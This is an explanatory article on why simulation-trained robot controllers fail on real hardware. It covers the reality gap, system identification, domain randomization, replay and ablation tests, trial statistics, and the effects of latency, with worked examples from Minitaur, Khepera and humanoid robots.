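# Documented failures of simulation-trained controllers on physical hardware

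## What a simulation-trained controller is and what changes on hardware

A simulation-trained controller is a control program, usually a neural network, that learned its behaviour wholly or mostly in a computer simulation of the machine it will run. Engineers build these controllers for walking robots, drones, robot arms and hands, and the heating and cooling of buildings. They call the physical machine the plant. A controller often performs worse on the plant than it did in the simulator, and sometimes it fails outright. How often this happens varies considerably by field. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, walking controllers now routinely move from simulator to robot without further training. Manipulation is harder because contact, deformation and vision all differ from their simulated versions, and training for it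 typically still requires some real data.

### From the simulator to the robot

Minitaur, a small and mechanically simple four-legged robot, makes a convenient example. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how their group at Google taught it to walk. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training adjusts the policy, the function that turns sensor readings into commands. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected return:

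J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Minitaur was rewarded for walking fast and wasting little energy. Training in the simulator took two to three hours.

Engineers then copy the finished policy onto the robot's computer. On a typical legged robot, sensors measure the joint angles and the tilt of the body, and the policy converts those readings into a target angle for each joint. A PD loop, a simple low-level controller that usually runs faster than the policy, converts each target into a torque:

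torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint velocity

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. The constants Kp and Kd set the strength of each term. The motor delivers approximately that torque, the legs push against the ground, the body moves, and the sensors measure the result.

In a basic simulator, these steps happen in strict order and take no time. On the robot, sensing, computation and movement happen at the same time, so the policy may be acting on an outdated reading. The torque is also limited to what the motor, gears and battery can deliver at that moment. Running a policy on hardware without further training there is called zero-shot transfer, and Ibarz and colleagues eventually achieved it with Minitaur. Before they corrected the simulator, they found that a policy learned in simulation "usually does not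 work well on the real robot".

### Why people train in simulation

Training a controller directly on a robot is slow and damages the hardware. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that deep reinforcement learning needs tens of millions of data samples to learn a usable gait, which can take months to collect on a robot. Early in training, the robot tries more or less random commands, and the jerky motion wears out the motors. It also can't balance yet, so it falls repeatedly and somebody has to stand by to pick it up.

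Falls in simulation don't damage a robot. Simulators also run much faster than real time, and a graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots in parallel. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. At that speed, a team can correct mistakes in the reward many times before testing a policy on the physical robot.

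Simulators also provide exact values for quantities that onboard sensors measure poorly, such as the velocity of the robot's body. Training can use these values to speed up learning, provided that the final policy can work without them.

Learning directly on hardware is still possible. Ibarz and colleagues cite a four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch with two hours of its own data, and a later method that needed only five minutes of data. Both relied on algorithms that learn far more from each sample than the usual ones do.

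### The reality gap and the performance gap

People use "reality gap" for two different things, and it helps to keep them apart. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, reserve the term for the difference between the simulated and the real system. That difference has two main parts: how the next state follows from the current state and command, and what the sensors report in a given state. The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in the two places:

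G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A policy's performance gap is J_sim(π) − J_real(π), its expected return in simulation minus its expected return on hardware. Ibarz and colleagues call this difference the "reality gap", a term also used for the mismatch in physics between simulator and hardware, so readers have to check which one an author means. Two policies trained in the same simulator face the same mismatch in physics but can have very different performance gaps, because one may rely on a badly modelled detail that the other doesn't use.

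Aljalbout and colleagues write the overall objective as minimising G, the gap between a policy's performance in simulation and on hardware. This makes sense only alongside a demand for good performance on the hardware, because a policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. Suppose policy A earns 100 in simulation and 60 on the robot, while policy B earns 50 and 45. B has the smaller gap, 5 against 40, but A is the better walker. A policy that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap of roughly zero.

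J_real is also hard to measure. Simulator rewards often depend on quantities that the robot's sensors don't provide, such as the exact collisions between bodies, so experimenters tend to use success rates or task-specific metrics instead.

### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

Simulator errors can hurt performance on hardware more than random errors would, because training reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the physics. *Physical AI* lists several such mistakes, including bodies that pass slightly into each other, spurious kicks from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. If a simulated leg gets a small free push each time its foot sinks into the floor, the controller will, with enough training, learn to sink the foot. As a quick check, the monograph recommends replaying successful behaviour with a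 smaller time step or slightly altered contact settings and discarding whatever stops working.

Roboticists met this problem in the early 1990s. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for a Paris conference in December 1991, Brooks thought it a near certainty that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on ...". He was a leading figure in behaviour-based robotics, whose researchers built controllers that linked sensors directly to motors and distrusted elaborate models. His warning was aimed at evolutionary robotics, in which researchers scored a population of controllers, then copied and mutated the best. Simulation appealed to them because this process took many trials, which were slow to run on hardware. One group had needed 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance on a real robot.

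In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how noise in simulation affects a controller's transfer to hardware. They evolved controllers for obstacle avoidance and light seeking in a simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. The simulated sensors and motors had either no noise, the level measured on the real robot, or double that level. The researchers then scored, out of ten, how closely each controller's behaviour on the real Khepera matched its behaviour in simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise; for light seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective and each average covers only five runs, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact values.

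One controller trained in the noise-free simulator learned to circle the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on the side where its network did not respond to them. Another controller came to depend on the simulator's doubled noise. When the robot faced the lamp, its two light sensors were both only just lit, and in simulation the noise sometimes raised both readings together and drove the robot forward. The real Khepera had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

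### Why nobody needs a perfect simulator

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulation only needs to be accurate in the features that the controller uses. No simulation can copy the real world perfectly, because it models a finite number of real features and models each of them inexactly. Jakobi proposed modelling a small set of those features reasonably well and varying everything else in the simulation at random from trial to trial. A controller that depends on one of these arbitrary features will then score well on some trials and badly on others, and selection will eliminate it. He reported success with a Khepera robot on a simple memory task, and with a camera-equipped robot that steered towards a triangle and away from a square. He said the hardest part was identifying which features of the simulation were arbitrary.

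Aljalbout and colleagues take much the same position three decades later. They say that replicating the real system exactly is impractical, and that a policy can transfer successfully without it as long as the policy tolerates the differences. In one study they cite, of controllers that plan with a model of the plant, choosing the simulator's parameters for control performance worked better than using the most likely physical values.

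### Where the mismatch comes from

The survey sorts the causes into four groups: dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

Dynamics covers how the plant and its surroundings move. Simulators usually treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid, simplify contact with the ground, and leave out the battery. Leaving out the battery matters for a walking robot because a motor's available torque falls with the battery's voltage, so a fast leg movement that worked in simulation may need more torque than the motor can supply on a drained battery.

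Simulations often simplify sensor noise by adding random noise of a fixed size to each reading. Real sensor noise depends on temperature, motion and surfaces, and an error at one instant tends to persist into the next. A policy trained only on the simplified noise can overfit to it and fail on hardware.

Actuation is the path from command to motion. Many simulated motors instantly produce exactly the requested torque, whereas real ones lag, have dead zones and contain gears with play in them. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter or limit commands in ways the user cannot inspect. These differences typically cause jerky, delayed or unstable movement, especially at speed.

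System design covers the rest of the engineering, including communication links, safety limits, and software that runs at different rates in the simulator and on the robot. For instance, if data packets go missing for long enough, a safety routine may slow the robot to a stop. A policy trained without this routine can then freeze or make jerky motions unlike any it learned.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A weak battery counts as dynamics here, though an observer would probably blame the motors. *Physical AI* includes actuators in dynamics and adds two more gaps. One arises when the robot meets situations that training never covered, and the other when the simulator's test of success credits something that would not count as success in reality. There is also no consensus on which source matters most, as Ibarz and colleagues note. For legged robots, they found that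 the main causes were the behaviour of the actuators and the simulator's lack of latency (the delay between a command and its visible effect).

A small error from any source can grow because the controller has to act on the consequences of its own last action. For example, if a foot lands slightly late, the body may tilt further than it ever did in training, which makes the next command worse. This difference between the situations met in training and in use is called distribution shift. In the worst case, if a policy that imitates an expert errs with probability ε at each step, its extra loss over T steps can grow as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss. A policy trained by reinforcement learning handles this somewhat better because its training includes recovering from its own errors, though only those the simulator could produce.

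### Two standard remedies and their costs

System identification means measuring the real system to set the simulator's parameters. Engineers run chosen commands on the robot, record what happens, and adjust masses, friction, motor strength and delays until the simulation reproduces the recording. This takes robot time, and the results depend on which experiments are run. *Physical AI* suggests fast reversals to expose the response of the actuators, controlled pushes for friction and loaded lifts for inertia. Gentle motion through free air reveals little. Different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller gain can also produce almost identical recordings, so a good fit does not by itself show that the values are correct. Adjusting parameters cannot make up for a mechanism the simulator lacks, such as a twisting cable. The measurements also become less accurate as parts wear.

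Domain randomization leaves the uncertainty in place and trains the policy to live with it. The simulator draws new parameters again and again during training, perhaps a heavier body in one run and a slippery floor in the next, and the policy has to maximise its average return over all of them:

maximise over π: E_ξ[ J(π; ξ) ]

where ξ stands for one draw of the simulator's parameters. This is close kin to Jakobi's proposal of 1997. It spares engineers much of the painstaking measurement, and the price comes out of performance. A gait that must work on ice and on carpet will probably be a careful one on both, and Ibarz and colleagues note that more variety in training can lower a policy's performance, though a larger network often softens the loss. *Physical AI* warns that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without curing the failures that appear in deployment. A range may even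 contain the true value and do little good, if training almost never draws a value near it.

Most teams combine the two, measuring what they can and randomizing around the measured values. In the last step of the recipe from Aljalbout and colleagues, engineers test the policy on the real machine, then adjust the simulator and train again. *Physical AI* points out that "zero-shot" usually means only that nobody trained the policy further on the target robot. The team may still have used data from that robot to set the simulator's parameters or to choose among several trained policies.

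## Testing what caused a hardware failure

When a policy that worked in simulation fails on the robot, watching the failure seldom reveals the cause. Late commands, a weak motor and two swapped joints can all make a robot shake and fall over. Engineers usually start with the easiest checks. They confirm that the policy and the robot are exchanging the right numbers, then compare how the simulator and the robot respond to identical commands, before changing the simulator and retraining the policy.

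### Errors in the interface

A policy outputs a plain list of numbers, and the robot's software has to interpret them exactly as the simulator did. The simulator may list the joints leg by leg while the robot's driver groups them by type, so that a knee receives a command meant for a hip. One side may use degrees and the other radians, which makes every angle wrong by a factor of about 57. If the gains Kp and Kd on the motor controllers differ from the training values, the same target angle produces a different torque. If a policy trained to act 50 times a second runs at 100, the robot will move about half as far between readings as it did in training. Aljalbout and colleagues also list missing filters and safety checks among such mismatches.

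Two quick tests catch many of these errors. With the robot on a stand, an engineer moves one joint at a time by a small known angle and checks which joint moved, in which direction and how far. The engineer then feeds the same recorded sensor readings to the policy on the training computer and the copy on the robot. The outputs should match apart from rounding.

### Replaying the same commands

The next step is the replay test. The engineer records the commands from a run on the robot along with the motion that followed, puts the simulated robot in the same starting position, and feeds it the same commands. The policy takes no part, so nothing corrects an error once it appears. Engineers call this running open loop. Aljalbout and colleagues give a formula for the disagreement, the offline replay error:

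E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real) ‖²

Here sₜ is the state of the robot at time step t, such as its joint angles and velocities, and T is the number of steps. A large value is a strong sign of a reality gap, but comparing the two motion traces is a better way to find its source. If the robot's motion has the right shape but starts late, the likely cause is latency, which the engineer can measure directly by sending a short pulse to one joint. Motion that is too small or too sluggish suggests wrong gains, friction or a motor at its limit. If the traces agree while the legs hang in the air but diverge once the feet touch the ground, the most likely cause is the contact model.

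When the traces agree throughout but the policy still fails, the problem may lie in what the policy senses. *Physical AI* recommends comparing simulated and real sensor readings in matching states. It also suggests sorting the failures by object, layout and starting position to check whether training covered the situations where they occur.

The monograph illustrates this reasoning with robots that open office drawers. At one site, the robots grasp the handle correctly and then stall. In a simulated copy, they make the same approach and open the drawer easily. Since the simulator reproduces the approach but not the stall, the error is probably in the simulated drawer. Pulling the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacks. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar distinction between robot and object in its replays. It holds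 the robot's settings fixed while varying the object's parameters, and measures the arm's response separately from the object's behaviour.

*R2S-Eval* (2026) found that in replays involving contact, a slight error in an object's starting position can change the timing of contact, so that a run that succeeded on the robot fails in simulation. Its procedure shifts the object by up to a centimetre in each direction and varies its rotation, trying up to eight times until a replay succeeds. This is reasonable for producing simulated copies of real runs, but a test of the simulator should also count the failed attempts.

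Some mismatch is also normal. *FactoryBench* (2026) replayed 1,155 recorded episodes of a UR3, a small industrial arm, and found an average joint error of 3.65 degrees and a gripper position error of about 13 millimetres. The median error in the gripper's orientation was 2,605 milliradians, or roughly 149 degrees. Joint errors of a few degrees can't turn a gripper that far, so the replay probably contains an interface error in which the simulator and the robot represent orientation differently.

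### Why feedback enlarges a small mismatch

A replay can look almost perfect even though the policy fails, because feedback changes how much a small error matters. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example from an open-source control software project, compares two plants:

P₁(s) = 100 / (s + 1)

P₂(s) = 100 / ((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

Each factor in these denominators represents a lag. Given a constant command, the output of both plants rises gradually to 100 times the command's size, with a time constant of one second. P₂ has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. Over six seconds the two responses look nearly identical, and some measurement noise would make it very hard to tell which plant produced the data.

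When a controller measures the output and corrects the error, however, P₁ settles quickly, while P₂ oscillates with growing swings. Each correction to P₂ takes effect slightly late, after the output has passed its target, and pushes it too far the other way. Lowering the controller's gain from 1 to 0.2 makes P₂ stable again. A policy that reacts gently to each reading may therefore tolerate a lag that destabilizes one that reacts strongly.

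Plants that respond differently to the same command can also behave alike under feedback. The output of a third plant, 100/(s − 1), grows without bound under a constant command, yet with feedback the plant behaves almost exactly like P₁. Control engineers measure this similarity with the ν-gap, which runs from 0 to 1 and is small when two systems behave alike under feedback. JuliaControl calculates a ν-gap of 0.89 between P₁ and P₂, but only 0.02 between P₁ and the third plant. So a small replay error doesn't rule out the simulator as the cause of a failure, and a large one may be unrelated to it.

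For this reason, it helps to rerun the policy in simulation as well as replay its recorded commands. *SimEX* (2026) describes a system that does this after each robot run. An AI coding agent adjusts the simulator until the same policy reproduces the behaviour that mattered on the robot. It then proposes causes, predicts what fixing each one would improve, and tests those predictions in simulation. The agent itself judges whether the simulated and real runs match, so the result still needs checking on the robot.

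### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test of a suspected cause is an ablation on hardware. The engineer removes one feature from the simulator, or adds a missing one, and keeps everything else the same, then retrains the policy and runs it on the robot.

*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a scanning robot trained in a learned simulator. The researchers removed or weakened five of the simulator's components, one at a time. The real robot succeeded in only 5 of 100 episodes without an intermediate representation called the shared structural domain, but in 99 of 100 without a distillation step. All five weakened simulators gave 100% success in simulation, so the hardware failures could not have been predicted from simulated results alone.

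Ablations aren't always so decisive. In *FinsSim* (2026), an underwater robot had to hold its position at eight setpoints. Without domain randomization, the policy trained on a calibrated model of the water's forces met the standard, while policies trained on two other water models failed at all eight. The replay errors ranked the models in the same order, which is decent evidence that they were relevant to this task. But removing the simulated lag of the thrusters lowered the errors and also reduced the number of successes to six of eight. The paper calls that result inconclusive. The effect of domain randomization also varied with the random seed used in training, so in an ablation with one training run per condition, a lucky run can look like an effect.

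### Ranking the evidence for a cause

Published explanations of hardware failures rest on very different amounts of evidence. From strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What the researchers did | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware ablation | Changed one simulator feature, retrained, and compared the policies on the robot | Chance differences between training runs, or too few trials |
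| Fix that restored performance | Changed something, after which the policy worked | Other changes made at the same time, or a fix that compensates for a different fault |
| Replay mismatch | Showed that simulator and robot respond differently to the same commands | The difference may not matter to the policy |
| Conjecture | Offered an explanation without testing it | The real cause may be something else entirely |

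A successful fix ranks below an ablation largely because tuned parameters can hide the real fault. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior*, recommend using this deliberately: they choose parameter values that reproduce the robot's behaviour, even if those values differ from the measured ones, to make up for physics the simulator omits. A PD loop shows how this works. Suppose the real loop acts on a position reading that is d seconds old. The old angle is approximately the current angle minus d × velocity, so the torque becomes

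torque ≈ Kp × (target − angle) − (Kd − Kp·d) × velocity

The delay has reduced the effective damping by Kp·d. An engineer who lowers the simulator's damping by the same amount will get nearly the same motion, and a policy trained there may transfer. The fault would still be the unmodelled delay, but the successful transfer could easily be taken as evidence that the damping was wrong. *Physical AI* suggests testing such corrections at speeds, loads and contact points outside the data used to fit them, because a correction that works for the wrong reason is likely to fail there.

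### Finding the parameters that matter before deployment

Hardware tests are slow, so engineers want to know in advance which parameters deserve careful measurement. Local sensitivity analysis changes one parameter slightly in simulation and calculates how much the motion changes:

Sⱼₖ = pₖ × ∂zⱼ/∂pₖ

Here zⱼ is one part of the motion, such as a cart's position, and pₖ is one parameter, such as the cart's friction. Multiplying by pₖ puts parameters with different units on a common scale, so a 1% rise in pₖ changes zⱼ by about Sⱼₖ/100. The parameters to measure first are those with a high sensitivity and an uncertain value.

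Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a motorised cart that must move to keep the pole upright. They trained the same small neural network on two models of their lab equipment. The detailed model included friction at the cart and the hinge. The simplified model left out both kinds of friction and some rotational effects, and used a linear approximation that holds only near the upright position.

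Two controllers, one trained on a simplified model and the other on a detailed model, balanced the pendulum in simulation. The simplified-model controller also balanced it in the detailed model, although the cart moved slightly beyond its permitted 0.2 metres. On the real equipment, this controller failed in three of five runs, twice within about five seconds. In the other two runs, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook. The detailed-model controller kept the pendulum upright even after taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

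The local analysis made it seem safe to omit these parameters, because their sensitivities were fairly low for the pendulum without a controller. Xu and Tran then added a global measure, which estimates a parameter's influence over a range of values, and calculated it with each controller running. Cart friction ranked fifth of twelve parameters with the controller from the simplified model and ninth with the other controller. They concluded that the missing friction contributed significantly to the failures.

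That is plausible, since on the parameter values they list, friction supplies about two fifths of the damping on the cart's motion and the motor's back-voltage supplies the rest. But the experiment changed several features together, so it is good evidence that the simplified model as a whole caused the failure, while the claim that friction in particular caused it remains a conjecture backed by simulation. Testing that conjecture would mean restoring only the cart friction to the model, retraining, and running the new controller on the real cart. The method can also rank only the parameters that a model contains. Xu and Tran could assess the missing friction because they had a second model that included it.

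### How many trials a claim needs

Before looking for the cause of a drop in performance, it's worth checking how well anyone has measured the drop. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For k successes in n trials, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its endpoints are

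[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 hardware trials, p̂ = 0.6 and the interval is 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 39% to 78%. If the same policy succeeded in 90% of several thousand simulated trials, the apparent drop is 30 percentage points, but the true drop could easily be 12 or 51. More trials narrow the range slowly. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for resolving differences below ten points, but even with 100 episodes, the margin is about ten points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

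Comparing two policies is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. *Physical AI*, a separate survey that shares its short title with the Shanghai monograph, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large differences need far fewer trials, and one as large as 5 in 100 against 99 in 100 is clear without a statistical test. Intermediate differences are harder to judge. In one comparison from *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a policy trained on plain simulated scenes succeeded on the real robot in 1 of 20 attempts, and one trained with varied backgrounds succeeded in 6 of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.09, which means that if the backgrounds made no difference,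 a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a robot fails with probability q on each run, the chance of 30 runs without a failure is (1 − q)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A robot that fails in nearly one run out of ten still has a 5% chance of passing a 30-run test without a failure. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the team reported all of them. Runs that share an operator or a setup may not be independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the sample size is the number of objects, so 30 grasps of three new objects are a sample of three.

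Teams that can't do hundreds of runs can learn more from each one by scoring how far the robot progressed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a method that needed 18 runs with graded scores to establish a difference that took 80 runs when each was scored only as a success or failure. Teams that also record the stage each run reached know where to start the next replay.

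## Delays and oscillation

Latency, the delay between a command and its visible effect, builds up while the sensor produces a reading, the computer processes it and runs the policy, the message travels to the motor, and the motor responds.

Many simulators omit delays. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), they advance the physics only after the policy returns an action, so no simulated time passes while the policy computes.

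### Why a late correction causes oscillation

Consider a controller that tries to bring some quantity x, such as the tilt of a body, back to zero. It measures x and makes it shrink at a rate proportional to the measurement. If the measurement is T seconds old, then

dx/dt = −K x(t − T)

Here K is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. With no delay, x decays smoothly to zero, and a larger K makes it decay faster. With a delay, the controller is still acting on an old positive reading when x reaches zero, so x overshoots.

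Whether the swings shrink or grow depends on the product KT. At the boundary between the two, x swings steadily, so we can try x = cos(ωt), where ω sets the speed of the swing. Substituting this into the equation gives

ω sin(ωt) = K cos(ωt − ωT)

The two sides first match at all times when K = ω and ωT = π/2, which means KT = π/2, or about 1.57. Each correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Below this value the swings die out, and above it they grow. With K = 80 per second, the limit is a delay of 19.6 ms:

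| Delay | KT | Behaviour of x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 0.24 | Decays to zero without overshooting |
| 17 ms | 1.36 | Swings about 14 times a second, with each cycle about 65% as large as the one before |
| 20 ms | 1.60 | Swings grow by about 5% per cycle and double in about a second |

A controller can work at one delay and fail when the delay rises by three milliseconds. Halving the gain K doubles the delay the controller can tolerate but slows its corrections.

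The amount of delay a walking policy tolerates depends on how the robot moves. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two policies for a four-legged robot, both trained without delay. One always kept at least one foot on the ground, while the other spent 22–26% of the time in the air. Adding 20 ms of delay in simulation raised the first policy's velocity error from 0.19 to 0.26 and the airborne policy's from 0.17 to 0.47. The airborne policy also transferred worse to the real robot. Timing is a plausible reason, but the study tested the added delay only in simulation.

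Delays can matter much less in slower tasks. In the simulated tests of *NavRL++* (2026), latency reduced a robot navigation policy's success rate by about 1–3%, while perception failures reduced it by more than 5%.

### Getting Minitaur to run

*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the original account of how Google's researchers transferred running gaits to the four-legged Minitaur. They first trained a policy in a standard simulator, PyBullet, where it learned a slow walk, but the real robot fell immediately.

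Part of the trouble was the simulated motor. A real PD loop calculates its output from the joint's current angle and velocity. PyBullet instead treated the position command as a constraint on where the joint would be at the end of the time step:

Kp × (target − final angle) + Kd × (target velocity − final velocity) = 0

The simulator solves for a motion that satisfies this equation, so it accounts for the effect of a correction before applying it. A real controller can measure that effect only afterwards. With large gains, the simulated motor can therefore stay stable while a real one oscillates.

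Tan and colleagues replaced the constraint with a model of a direct-current motor. The PD loop sets a voltage, which determines the current and then the torque:

current = (voltage − Kt × speed) / R

torque = Kt × current

Kt is a constant of the motor, R is its electrical resistance, and Kt × speed is the voltage that a spinning motor generates against its supply. Even with this model, controllers that worked in simulation often left the real Minitaur sinking to its feet or unable to lift them. This happened because a real motor's torque saturates, or levels off, as the current rises. After the researchers added saturation to the model, a simulated motor following a sine wave agreed with a real one.

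They then measured the latency by sending a motor a voltage pulse lasting one time step, which made it move slightly, and timing how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 ms for the PD loop, which ran on a microcontroller, and typically 15–19 ms for the policy, which ran on a separate computer. Since the policy acted 150 to 200 times a second, the effect of each action showed up two to four actions later. To reproduce the delay, the simulator stored recent sensor readings and gave the controller one of the right age.

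With both changes, a galloping gait emerged in training. It reached about 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

To test what the changes contributed, Tan and colleagues trained three groups of 100 controllers for a second gait, trotting. One group trained in the original simulator, another in the original simulator with random pushes, and the third in the improved simulator with random pushes. The team then took the three controllers with the best simulated returns from each group and ran each one three times on the robot. All nine had done well in simulation. On the robot, the controllers from the improved simulator performed about as well as they had in training, but those from the original simulator performed poorly, with or without random pushes. Training with pushes did not make up for the original simulator's inaccurate motor model and missing delay.

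This is good evidence that the two changes together mattered, though the nine runs per group came from only three controllers. The evidence on latency alone is weaker. The paper states that controllers failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either the motor model or the latency, but it gives no figures for the separate tests.

More recently, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of delay on a real UR7e arm. The policy controlled the arm from camera images, acting ten times a second. The arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, including 5 ms to run the neural network. When the researchers artificially increased the network's running time to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially. The paper doesn't report scores, but the policy and the arm were the same in both conditions, so the added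 delay is very likely the cause.

### Readings that arrive late or out of order

A robot's sensor readings can differ in age. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) describes this problem on Asimov, the company's open-source humanoid. Asimov's motors share a communication line called a CAN bus, and the computer reads them one after another. By the time it has read the ankles, its readings from the first hip motors are 6–9 ms old. A simulator that reports every joint at the same instant therefore gives the controller different input from what it receives on the real robot.

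Early versions of the robot oscillated violently on startup. Menlo's *Deep Dive* attributes this partly to the values of Kp and Kd in the simulator, which made the simulated joints underdamped. A joint with inertia I is underdamped when

Kd < 2√(Kp × I)

and it then swings past its target before settling. The gains on the real motors were fine, but the policy had learned to control underdamped joints, and on the robot its corrections overshot.

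The other part of the problem, according to Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment*, was that the computer requested motor readings in sequence but sometimes received the replies out of order. The policy corrected for old, shuffled readings as if they were real leg movements, and this made the legs swing. Engineers changed the software to read the motors at the intended rate and wait for the replies in the expected order.

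Menlo had to fix both the gains and the message order. Correcting the gains alone left the policy receiving shuffled readings, and fixing the order alone left it overshooting. An engineer who tried one repair, saw the robot still shaking and undid it would have discarded half of the solution.

Menlo also cites as support that the policy's output matched the response of an underdamped system. This match is weaker evidence than the failed single repairs, because delayed feedback can produce a similar decaying oscillation, as in the 17 ms example above. Menlo doesn't report how many trials it ran for any of these comparisons.

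Wireless links delay messages by varying amounts and lose some of them. Purves and Liò (2026), in *CALF*, studied this with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They ran the simulation on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and the policy on a desktop computer, so readings and commands crossed a real network. A policy scores one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Policies trained without a network averaged 495 when everything ran on one machine, 173 over ordinary Wi-Fi, and 92 over Wi-Fi with extra delay and 10% message loss.

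The physics was identical throughout, so errors in it can't explain the drop. Network delay probably doesn't explain all of the drop either, because the average had already fallen to 288 over an Ethernet cable with about 2 ms of delay and no lost messages. Some other effect of splitting the system across two computers may account for much of the loss.

Training with simulated delay, variation and message loss raised the score on the worst network from 92 to 378. Purves and Liò conclude that variation and loss do more damage than a constant delay. On that network, policies trained with random extra delay scored 315 and those trained with a constant 50 ms delay scored 275, but with ten training runs per condition, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper gives 218 for what appears to be the same constant-delay condition, which would make the advantage of random delay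 clear. The comparison also measures which training helps, which is slightly different from which fault does the most harm.

### Running the policy at the wrong rate

A policy can also fail because it acts more or less often than it did in training. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms guided by images and written instructions, shows how this leads to overshoot. At the training rate of 20 actions a second, the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives. Policies therefore learn to request nearly the maximum of 5 cm to move less than 1 cm. At five actions a second, the arm has time to complete about 64% of the movement, so the same request moves it more than 3 cm and it overshoots.

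Physical robots are also sensitive to how often the policy acts. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), researchers trained navigation policies at 20 actions a second, ran them on physical robots at several rates, and concluded that timing caused part of the sim-to-real gap. When the policy acted more often than the robot's laser scanner refreshed, it issued several commands based on the same scan.

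A faster policy can cause more jitter on hardware, even when training and deployment use the same rate. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) found this with a Franka arm reaching towards targets. They tested a grid of Kp and Kd values, calibrated the simulator separately for each combination, and trained new policies at four rates. Across the grid, 21.8% of the runs on the real arm ended in jitter at 100 actions a second, compared with 5.0% at ten.

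Stiff, heavily damped joints oscillated most, even though calibration had matched them to the simulator over ten times more closely than the other joints. The stiff joints were stable when following smooth commands and oscillated only when the policy was reacting to its own readings. Varying the simulator's parameters by up to 10% during training didn't stop the oscillation.

Bronars and colleagues suggest that at a lower rate the joints have time to settle before the policy acts again. A simple calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a controller waits until each command has taken full effect before taking its next measurement, and each correction removes a fraction g of the remaining error:

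xₙ₊₁ = (1 − g) xₙ

If the controller waits out the delay before each new correction, the error shrinks whenever g is between 0 and 2, however long the delay. But a robot that is falling over doesn't have time to wait.

### Choosing a remedy

The most direct remedy is to measure the delay and add it to the simulator. *Booster Gym* (2025), which presents a training framework for humanoids, measured the delay by commanding a joint to move by 0.1 radians and recording when its position changed. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) timed the messages to and from the four-legged robot and delayed the simulated commands by 5 ms.

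Published delays aren't always comparable, because they cover different parts of the control loop. *Reflex* (2026), for example, reports a median of 69 ms from the camera's exposure to the policy's next step, which excludes motor delay. A team that copies a number from another robot's paper could easily count part of the delay twice or miss part of it.

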